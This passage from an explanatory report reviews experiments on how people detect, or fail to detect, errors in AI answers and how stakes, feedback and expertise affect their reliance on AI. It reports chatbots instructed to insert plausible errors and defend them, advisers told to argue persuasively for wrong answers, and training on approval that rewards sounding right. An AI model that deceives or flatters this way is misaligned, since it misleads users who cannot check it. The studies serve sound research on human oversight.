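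The people in Wen's study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, however unrealistic the training was. But the failed replication changes what we can conclude from this. The same kind of training can make a model more accurate if it has the information to answer correctly, while a model without that information can raise its score only by sounding right. The danger should therefore be greatest on questions that are too hard for the model to answer and for the raters to judge, and Wen's results are a poor guide to how often ordinary chatbot training has this effect.

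### When correctness and honest doubt earn approval

Raters reward correct answers whenever they can recognise them. Raters who are better at finding errors are less likely to give a wrong answer a high score. On some tasks, developers can also replace human judgment with a program that tests code or checks a proof.

People don't always prefer the more accurate system, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how often GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly when a user argued for a wrong answer. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree strongly with the user. In two studies with 398 people, participants rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

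But the versions told to flatter users scored no higher than the ordinary one, so approval did not keep rising with agreement. The participants were also discussing political opinions or improving emails, so they had little chance to notice factual errors. Their ratings show that they disliked greater disagreement from an assistant, but don't show that they would choose a wrong answer over a right one.

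Models that hedge where they are more likely to be wrong could restore the signal the tenant would have had from the neighbour. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges on 200 of the 1,000. A reader looks up every hedged answer and finds all the errors among them. The reader will catch about 20 errors if the chatbot hedges at random, but 70 for the same amount of work if 70 of the hedged answers are wrong.

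Steyvers's experiment suggests that readers would respond to such hedges, but training models on human approval may remove them. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models sound too certain partly because people prefer confident answers. Developers who want useful hedges would then have to reward a model for admitting doubt when it is likely to be wrong, even if raters prefer the confident version.

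## Which errors people notice and which they miss

The four views disagree about whether people look for errors in an AI answer and about what they would find if they looked. Psychologists studied the second question long before chatbots existed.

### The Moses illusion

In experiments published in 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The participants who answered "two" knew that the story was about Noah. A warning that some questions might contain errors didn't prevent the mistake. Participants read the questions aloud, so they had not simply skipped the name.

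When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people who know it was Noah often miss the error because Moses fits the context. Both are Old Testament figures who receive instructions from God, and both have a famous story about water. If the question names Richard Nixon instead, people notice at once. So even people who know the truth catch an error only if it looks out of place.

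A language model writes words that are likely in their context, so a chatbot's errors are usually plausible. They are more like saying that Moses took the animals on the ark, when it was Noah, than like saying that Nixon did. If a chatbot gets a deadline wrong, it will give the wrong number of days rather than something unrelated, such as a colour. Even a tenant who had once read the deposit rule might not notice that "thirty days" was wrong.

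The comparison is limited because people answering a question may silently correct a slip in it, as listeners do in conversation. A reader deciding whether to use an AI answer has more reason to be critical.

### An experiment with three kinds of flaw

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how often people notice different flaws in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 American online workers a single case: a picture of an everyday situation, a short description, the AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally wrong, and its verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

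The researchers had GPT-4 write sound reasoning, checked it by hand, and then damaged some of it according to fixed rules. To illustrate these rules with the tenant's question, suppose the sound version reads: "The landlord has twenty-one days to return the deposit. The period starts when the landlord receives the tenant's new address. The tenant moved out on 1 June and sent the address on 10 June. The deposit is therefore due by 1 July."

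| Flaw | Rule | The tenant's answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Delete a sentence that the conclusion depends on and smooth over the gap | The second sentence disappears, so nothing explains why the count starts on 10 June |
| Contradiction | Reverse the claim in one sentence so that it conflicts with the rest | "The tenant moved out on 1 June but has not sent the address" |
| Hallucination | Add a plausible detail that has no basis in the picture or description | "The tenant sent the address by registered post", when the tenant had sent a text message |

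The next table shows how many participants reported an error. Moral questions have no official answer, so a verdict counts as "right" if it matched the majority opinion of the people who had labelled the situations.

| Reasoning | Reported an error when the verdict was right | Reported an error when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
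| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Readers reported flaws much more often when the AI's verdict was wrong, but they were hardly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. They also reported errors in 27% of the sound reasoning that led to a wrong verdict, probably because they disliked the conclusion. Subtracting such false alarms from the detection rates leaves 55 percentage points for contradictions when the verdict was wrong and 51 when it was right. For omissions, the figures are 21 and 27.

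The question about errors prompted everyone to search for one, so these results don't show whether people would have looked without being asked. People probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use.

Participants could see the picture, so they could check invented details against it. The figure for hallucinations therefore applies to a chatbot that misdescribes a document the reader has open, but not to one that invents a fact about the world.

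### Why missing steps are hard to notice

A reader can notice a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and then see that it is missing. The remaining sentences in the tenant's answer are all true, and the date is correct. But a tenant who has not sent the landlord a new address would not learn from it that the period has not started.

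Averaged over right and wrong verdicts, participants noticed about 40% of omissions and wrongly flagged about 16% of sound reasoning. If a tenth of a chatbot's answers lacked a step, about 7% of the answers that passed such a reader's inspection would still lack one. If a tenth contained a contradiction instead, about 4% of those that passed would still contain one.

Omissions also reduced people's agreement with the AI and their trust in it the least. When the verdict was right, average agreement was 5.86 for sound reasoning, 5.15 with an omission and 4.62 with a contradiction. Trust was 4.45, 3.72 and 3.10, respectively.

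Park and colleagues also counted the participants who missed a flaw and still gave a high rating for agreement or trust. When the flaw was an omission, 42% of participants did this if the verdict was right and 35% if it was wrong. For the other two flaws, between 9% and 14% did. The paper gives conflicting figures for this measure, so the ranking of the flaws is more reliable than the size of the gap between omissions and the other two.

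Missing a flaw did not usually make people accept a wrong verdict. Average agreement with wrong verdicts was below 3 for every kind of reasoning, including sound reasoning. Participants had their own moral opinions, so they could reject a conclusion without finding the mistake behind it. A tenant who doesn't know the law can't reject wrong legal advice this way.

The detection rate for omissions may also have been low because participants had to report "a factual or logical error", and some may have seen a gap without considering it an error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention.

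A test with a language model in place of the human readers suggests that the wording of the instructions matters. The model flagged 31% of omissions when asked the same general question, and 79% when given definitions of the three flaws, with no more false alarms. A prompt to look for missing premises raised this to 90%, but the model also flagged half of the sound reasoning. People may respond to instructions differently, but the result makes it plausible that readers miss gaps partly because they are not looking for them.

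Park and colleagues argue that omissions are especially dangerous because they are also the most common flaw in the reasoning of leading commercial models. The evidence that they are the most common is weaker, since the team relied largely on a language model to find the flaws. In one check, the model flagged errors in 23% of GPT-5.2's answers. It also flagged errors in 20% of the reasoning that people had verified as sound, so many of these errors may be false alarms.

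### Confident wording hides flaws, but hedging does not reveal them

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" without changing its content. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. The reporting rate fell from 38.3% to 31.2% when the verdict was right and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it was wrong. The effect was strongest for omissions.

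When the wording was hedged, people reported errors at rates of 36.4% and 61.5%, slightly below the rates for neutral wording. This supports only half of the view that AI writing defeats sound human checking. If people searched for mistakes when they saw signs of doubt, they should have found more of them in hesitant reasoning than in neutral reasoning. Steyvers's participants did lower their confidence when an answer sounded unsure, but readers can do that without finding the mistake.

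### What 77 people did while they worked

To learn whether people look for errors without being asked, researchers have to watch them use a chatbot for something else. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people, recruited at two universities, as they worked on three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot had hidden instructions to include plausible errors and defend them if anyone objected.

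Each task gave participants a different way to catch the errors:

- In a survival quiz, they ranked 15 items by how useful each would be on the moon or in a desert, and had only their common sense to go on. The chatbot ranked a box of matches third for the moon, where experts put it last. One sample justification was that matches are crucial "due to limited oxygen availability", although matches need oxygen to burn.
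- In a summary task, they had a 700-word article about sneezing to compare with the chatbot's version, which contained 11 errors. Where the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, the chatbot wrote "cells".
- In a travel task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen and could search the web. The chatbot had 20 errors to offer, including wrong admission prices and attractions in other places.

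The researchers measured overreliance by how many errors remained in the final summary or travel plan, and by how much worse people ranked the survival items with the chatbot than without it. On average, people ranked the items worse with the chatbot in both survival scenarios.

A program then cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Of the 54 groups that passed consistency tests, 18 belonged to people with clearly high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues examined these 18 and described five behaviours. The last column below gives the view that each behaviour fits best.

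| Behaviour | Heavy overreliance | Light overreliance | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (travel) | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards | Cognitive surrender |
| Reading the task first (summary and travel) | Did not appear | Scrolled through the task page before relying on the chatbot | Looking for flaws |
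| Returning to the answer (quiz) | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items independently | Cognitive surrender |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and phrases | Looking for flaws |
| Hesitating (quiz) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Did not appear | AI writing defeats sound checking |

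People kept returning to the chatbot and copied its answer into their own work piece by piece. Both behaviours suggest that they surrendered their judgment to it, though the copying is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who pastes a paragraph unchanged also keeps its errors, so copying is almost the same thing as the overreliance it is supposed to explain. A person could also have read the paragraph carefully, found nothing wrong and then pasted it.

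Reading the task first is more informative because it doesn't by itself remove any errors. Some people with low overreliance said they had an outline or an idea of the answer in mind before they used the chatbot. This would help someone who looks for flaws, because readers can only notice that a claim is out of place if they have some expectation of what belongs there. More motivated participants may also have been more likely both to read the instructions and to correct mistakes.

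Some of the people who edited roughly had still checked the summary. One gave the chatbot the article, made "a rough review" of the summary and found it "basically consistent with the article". This closely matches the seems-good-enough heuristic. A summary that says "cells" instead of "particulates" is basically consistent with the article, so someone who checks it quickly won't notice the difference.

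The hesitation matters most for the disagreement between the views. In the recordings, participants paused for a long time on the quiz page, then typed and deleted text in the chatbot's window. One message in this group read, "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant argued with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". These people had noticed a flaw, so they weren't surrendering in the strict sense. They looked further, as the scanning view predicts, but by asking the chatbot they doubted.

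Liu and colleagues suggest that these participants sensed a problem but failed to verify the answer elsewhere. That criticism is a little unfair, since the quiz rules did not allow outside information. People could only trust their own judgment or ask the chatbot, which was instructed to defend its errors. Because the pattern comes from just nine people, it shows that readers who notice a flaw sometimes still accept a wrong answer, but not how often they do.

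None of the five behaviours is a test of whether people check only when checking is worth the effort. Every task had a 15-minute limit and the pay was the same throughout, so a person who copied quickly may have been managing their time. The researchers also inferred participants' thoughts from mouse movements and short written comments, but a pause might mean either doubt or distraction.

### An earlier experiment with ChatGPT

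In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group of 16 workers had no help, and another saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

ChatGPT's explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 59% to 74%. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help on the same claims. The explanations therefore added about 14 points to an error rate that was already about half. The 35% figure comes from roughly 70 judgments.

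People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. If many readers had noticed something odd and stopped to think, the wrong ones should have taken longer. The similar times suggest that most readers either didn't look for errors or looked and found none, but don't show which. Longer times with an explanation were associated with lower accuracy, perhaps because people spent more time on the claims they found hardest.

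In their comments, 40.7% of the participants who reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation gave a contradiction in the explanation as their reason. One claim, written in flowery language, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then stated that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York City. A participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will less often have the clue that helped these participants most.

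A false fact gave them no such clue. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. He ranked fifth, but when ChatGPT was asked to defend the claim, it repeated "third" along with the right number of wins.

Si and colleagues showed another group two explanations side by side for each claim, one arguing that it was true and one arguing that it was false. The second explanation gave Torre's correct rank, so readers could see that the two disagreed. When the single explanation was wrong, this group was right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only that explanation. When the single explanation was right, this group did worse, with 73% accuracy compared with 87%. Readers still had to guess which explanation to believe, as they do with a contradiction.

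### Long answers about things that do not exist

In *Plausibility as Failure*, three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. Some questions in the last round were about things that do not exist. Gemini described the results of an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place, and cited credible sources about related topics. When asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported a problem with that answer.

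The evaluators also rarely objected to irrelevant material. Asked about a trip to Japan that could only take place in mid-May, the chatbot LeChat recommended cherry blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the blossom would mostly be over. Long answers and long lists of references tended to earn better ratings, even when the references were poor.

The paper concludes that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more plausible and fluent. Its examples fit this conclusion but are weak evidence for it. The only evaluators were three members of the research team, and the researchers didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer or calculate a detection rate. Park's experiment on confident wording is a better test of a narrower claim.

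### Errors ranked from most to least noticed

The ranking below is based mainly on Park's experiment, the only one of these studies to measure how often people noticed different types of error under the same conditions.

| Type of error | How often readers notice it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The answer contradicts itself | About two thirds of the time when asked to look | Strong that people notice it more than a missing step, and Chen's experiment confirms that it lowers agreement |
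| 2. The answer invents a detail that the reader can compare with something on the screen | Also about two thirds | Moderate, from one experiment and almost level with contradictions |
| 3. The answer leaves out a necessary step | About 40% | Moderate, from one experiment whose wording may have lowered the rate |
| 4. The text swaps in a wrong name that fits the context | Most people miss it | Strong that people miss it, but weak for its place here, since the experiments used questions instead of AI answers |
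| 5. The answer states a false fact that fits the context and that the reader does not know to be false, like the tenant's thirty days | Rarely, unless the reader looks it up | Weak for any exact rate, but the text contains nothing to notice |

The most reliable part of the ranking is the gap between second and third place. The first two could easily swap, and an experiment that tested both the third and fourth might reverse their order. The table omits irrelevant material because the only evidence about it comes from three evaluators.

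## Whether stakes, feedback and track record change how closely people look

Even when an answer has no visible flaw, a reader may have reason to be careful, because a mistake might be expensive or the chatbot might have been wrong before. The tenant would have had both reasons if the deposit came to two months' rent and the same chatbot had already given a wrong notice period.

If people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, they should rely on AI less when the stakes are higher. If they learn from experience, they should also rely on it less when it has a bad record. But if they only scan for flaws, neither higher stakes nor a bad record will help them when an answer has no visible flaw.

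Shaw and Nave introduced rewards and feedback together, but two sets of experiments from 2026 help separate the effects of the two. One varied the money at stake, and the other varied the feedback without paying anyone for accuracy.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. Everyone could decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank, so people who doubted the AI did not have to think of a better answer.

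In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with three stored replies per question, showing one at random to anyone who asked. This time people without the AI declined 44% and people with it declined 3%.

The other three experiments used the same stored replies and gave half of the participants a financial incentive. Each right answer earned them 10 cents, each wrong answer cost them 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

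| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, who also rated their confidence | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 843 people, with a reminder of any payment rule at each question | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
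| 853 people, with the same reminders and the AI's answer always on screen | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have gotten questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own.

With no money at stake, they seem to have copied nearly everything. Two of the eighteen stored replies contained an answer the scoring key accepts (a green turtle and a white uniform), so copying every reply would have scored about 11%. The actual scores were between 7% and 10.5%.

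Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake. Skimming a reply would have given them little reason to doubt it. The three stored replies about the figurehead of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix* gave different answers (a boar, a crocodile and a wolf), but nobody saw more than one.

### What a penalty for mistakes changed

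People were more careful when money was at stake. In the two experiments where they chose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake did so on an average of 4.9 and 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for the others. Those with money at stake also rejected more of the advice they saw. In the last experiment, where everyone had to see the AI's answer, the share of correct answers still rose from 7.2% to 14.3% when mistakes cost money.

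Most of the problem remained even with money at stake. Under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment with 843 people, those who had the AI and money at stake got 16.0% of the questions right and 76.2% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents per person over the six questions. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

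Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining to answer, but none of the three experiments supported this. In the second and third, money raised the rate of declining by roughly the same number of percentage points with and without the AI. People who had an AI answer still responded to the cost of a mistake, but they started out much less willing to say they didn't know.

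The participants did not know that the AI was nearly always wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue from its errors that this can't be sensible delegation. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these could reasonably expect good answers about films. The experiments show what happens when that expectation is wrong, but they don't show how often people would decline if the AI were usually right.

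The sums were also small, and nobody recorded whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from doing that rather than from reading more closely.

### Stakes can change effort without improving judgment

People who try harder don't always do better. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose a disease in invented creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with suggestions from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50. The other read that it was life-threatening and expected £4.50, which they could lose if they made too many mistakes.

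With the AI's help, the high-stakes group spent longer on each case but was no more accurate and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right first answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, the estimated effect of extra time on this was almost zero. Perhaps people who looked at an ambiguous picture for a long time under pressure came to doubt themselves more than the AI. The sample is small and the task did not involve a chatbot, so the study doesn't show that high stakes usually do harm, but it is a reason not to assume that effort helps. In terms of the earlier rule for when to check, higher stakes increase the loss from an error but not the chance of finding it.

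Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary rewards encourage overreliance even among people who know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. Solving a problem takes effort and accepting a suggestion takes almost none, but a right answer earns the same either way. A person who wants the best return should accept the AI's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

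Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one costs 10 cents, and a person would pay 2 cents to avoid the effort of solving the problem. The last term is then 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone can do no better than to accept the suggestions of an AI that is right 70% of the time.

The researchers tested a remedy on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. With an ordinary reward for right answers, participants accepted the AI's suggestion without trying the picture themselves about 50% of the time. When half of the reward became a bonus for solving a picture independently, they did so only 13% of the time, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Accuracy rose on pictures that the AI was better at but fell on the rest, including those that people were better at. Some participants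 chose to solve a picture themselves but then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus.

A bonus offered only when the AI's confidence was low worked slightly better. Reliance fell to 20% and accuracy rose to 65.3%. Money strongly affected how often people relied on the AI, but only slightly affected how well they chose when to rely on it.

### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from an adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. Most were about physics, probability or logic. One was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother.

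Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told which answer to argue for. Depending on the condition, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer. Participants with feedback had learned the correct answer after each conversation.

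| Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about and had right (203 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about and had right (same 203 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

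People who got feedback learned quickly. In the first experiment, the adviser that was never right won 56% of its disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. That share rose to 61% in the last conversation, probably because participants knew little about that question.

In their final choice, participants who got no feedback followed an adviser that had given four wrong answers about as readily as one that had given four right answers. The 10-point gap in favour of the worse adviser in the last row is small enough to be chance. This row and the one above it are the best evidence that feedback made the difference, because they come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random.

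The 67% measures overreliance, here the share of participants who abandoned a correct belief. The adviser's last answer in that experiment was always wrong, and participants had begun with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%. Four conversations with a reliable adviser, each followed by proof that it was right, led them to change their minds. Feedback protects people from an adviser that is usually wrong, but it can make them more likely to accept a reliable adviser's occasional mistakes.

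Another 217 people in the same experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer, with no reasons. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations (17% against 42%), but feedback affected both groups similarly. With feedback, participants followed the hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. A bare hint contains almost nothing to scan for flaws, so these people must have been judging the adviser by its record.

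### Does trust start high?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust AI advisers from the beginning and that this trust "is lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, people sided with the AI in 83% of disagreements during the first conversation. After the AI had given four right answers, they sided with it in 90%, which was not a reliable increase.

The starting level was high, but the second half of the conclusion is less certain. In the third experiment, feedback lowered reliance on the bad adviser from 48% to 21% and raised reliance on the good one from 38% to 67%. In the fourth, most first conversations involved a right answer, but only half of the last ones did. Among conversations with an equal mix of right and wrong answers, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, though this result was weaker in another version of the analysis. People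 who are unsure of an answer may already trust the AI so much that a good record adds little, while those who are sure of their own answer seem to need a good record before they give it up.

### Doubting an answer without doubting the adviser

Participants without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, which were about questions they felt sure of, they sided with the AI in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had just resisted several false claims were no more suspicious of the AI in the last conversation. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

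People's opinions of an adviser didn't always match how often they followed it. In the first experiment, one adviser was never right. Participants followed it in 61% of the last conversations, yet afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants estimated that the adviser that was always right had made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three equally often.

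People resisted false answers better when they were more sure of the right one. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations with AI advisers, leaving out those in which the adviser's record could explain the result. The AI won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The researchers estimated that arguing for the right answer gave the AI an advantage of about 1 point when the participant had been 50% confident and about 17 points at 90%.

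But confidence protects people only when they are right, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, and on such questions true answers had almost no advantage over false ones.

Conversation sometimes exposed a false answer. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles every day would be half the size it is on day 10, which is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it backed down in 54% of conversations, since anyone who counts the doublings can see that day 5 is impossible. Across all disagreements, the AI persuaded 8% of participants when it backed down and 71% when it did not. But it backed down in only 4% of all conversations, and never in the fourth experiment.

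### Comparison with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults received advice either from GPT-5 or from another participant. The instructions called both "an advisor", and everyone got feedback. Across the five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

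A good track record helped the AI but not the human advisers. By the last conversation, an AI that had always been right won 90% of disagreements, and one that had been right half the time won 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Human advisers may not have benefited from a good record because they explained right answers badly. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall"), compared with about 5% for the AI.

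Human advisers won 65% of their last conversations when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued against it. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%. The AI's smaller drop would be expected if AI writing hides the signs that reveal when a person is defending a falsehood, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically reliable.

The experiment does not show that people would trust a chatbot over a knowledgeable friend. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and the researchers told them which side to take, so about half the time the advisers argued against their own first answer.

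### How far a few errors should move anyone

Following an adviser after it has been wrong four times looks careless, but it can be partly reasonable. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how much a record should change a person's estimate of an AI's accuracy:

new estimate = (weight × old estimate + right answers) ÷ (weight + right answers + wrong answers)

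The weight of an estimate is the number of past answers it counts as. Suppose someone expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, and this estimate has a weight of ten. Four errors in a row should lower it to 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. With a weight of 100, it should fall only to 80 ÷ 104, or 77%. Someone who has had years of good experience with chatbots therefore has some reason to treat a few mistakes as bad luck, though less if they were all on the same kind of question.

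Biswas and colleagues analysed data from 240 people who each worked through 30 tasks with an AI. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of cases, they did not change their estimate. On average, they changed it by about half as much as the formula implies, but when they did change it, they did so by almost the full amount. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they expected.

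People who report the same number as before may still have learned something, since they may round their answers or not bother to move the slider for a small change. Selecting only the reports that changed makes the average change look larger, so those reports don't show that people update correctly.

One study also found that people respond to an AI's errors, but only mildly, when deciding what to pay to use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI's attempts at drawing ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the AI had kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by only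 6 cents while the value fell by 20, and people who had seen only one error bid far too little. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have expected to do it badly.

Errors on easy diagrams did not reliably lower the bids more than errors on hard ones. People apparently responded to the number of mistakes and gave no extra weight to mistakes on easy diagrams.

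Older research found similar effects of feedback with other kinds of AI. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people's trust grew as they saw a system perform well and dropped after it misled them. The drop led them to make larger errors on the next task. Telling people how accurate an AI is can also help. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports that following a poor AI adviser made people worse at detecting lies than they would have been alone, unless they knew how accurate it was.

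### What the four views have to add

In both main sets of experiments, people relied heavily on the AI at first, then relied on it less when they had evidence of error or something to lose. They seldom found that evidence in the AI's answers. A participant who couldn't remember a turtle's colour had nothing to compare "grey" with, and someone unsure about a physics puzzle couldn't easily tell a good argument from a bad one.

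The view that people scan answers for obvious flaws explains why people without feedback followed good and bad advisers alike, but it leaves out how much people trust a source before they read its answer. A bad track record or a possible loss can make them reject an answer that looks fine, so the strict prediction that stakes and feedback don't help against hidden errors is wrong.

Cognitive surrender can't be a fixed habit either. When people who received feedback were sure of their own answer, they followed the always-wrong adviser only 21% of the time, and people with money at stake consulted the AI less. But without feedback or money at stake, participants copied so many wrong answers about films that "surrender" still describes their behavior well.

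The cost-benefit view correctly predicts that money affects how closely people look. But it also has to allow for people badly misjudging the chance of an error, which is how they could lose 36 cents in a game they could have left without losing anything. Feedback can correct that misjudgment, but higher pay does not.

Once people knew the results, they adjusted to an adviser's record within a few conversations, which gives some support to the view that human checking is sound. However, people who noticed false claims but had no outside confirmation did not rely less on the adviser that made them. Judging a source, rather than a single answer, seems to depend on learning how its answers turned out.

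It is uncertain how often that happens outside the laboratory. The advice in these experiments was deliberately wrong, and in Jones's, the AI was told to be as persuasive as possible and participants got no reward for correct answers. Participants also had little knowledge to check the advice against, so although they didn't learn without feedback, people may do so in subjects they know well. In everyday use, some errors become obvious, as when a program fails to run, but others emerge late or never. The tenant may learn that the limit is twenty-one days when the landlord replies. If the landlord pays on time or also believes the limit is thirty days, the tenant will never find out.

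## Whether expertise protects: doctors, lawyers and programmers

A housing lawyer who read the tenant's paragraph might see at once that thirty days is wrong, although nothing in the text gives the error away. Experts already know some of the facts that other readers would have to look up, so they should detect more errors. But their knowledge helps only if they look closely enough at the answer to apply it:

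detection rate = share of wrong answers examined × share of those in which the reader notices the error

Suppose a lawyer notices the error in 80% of the wrong answers they examine, but examines only 25% of all answers because the chatbot is usually right. The lawyer then detects 20% of the errors, the same share as a tenant who examines every answer but notices only 20% of the errors.

Knowing the subject raises the second number. Awareness that AI makes mistakes might raise the first, but it doesn't give anyone the right answer.

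### Radiologists and a misleading assistant

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

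| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists, who had the images in front of them, then got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

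The suggestions were only categories, so this experiment doesn't show how radiologists would respond to a chatbot's prose. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists less careful, as a good track record did in Jones's experiments.

### Trained doctors and flawed advice

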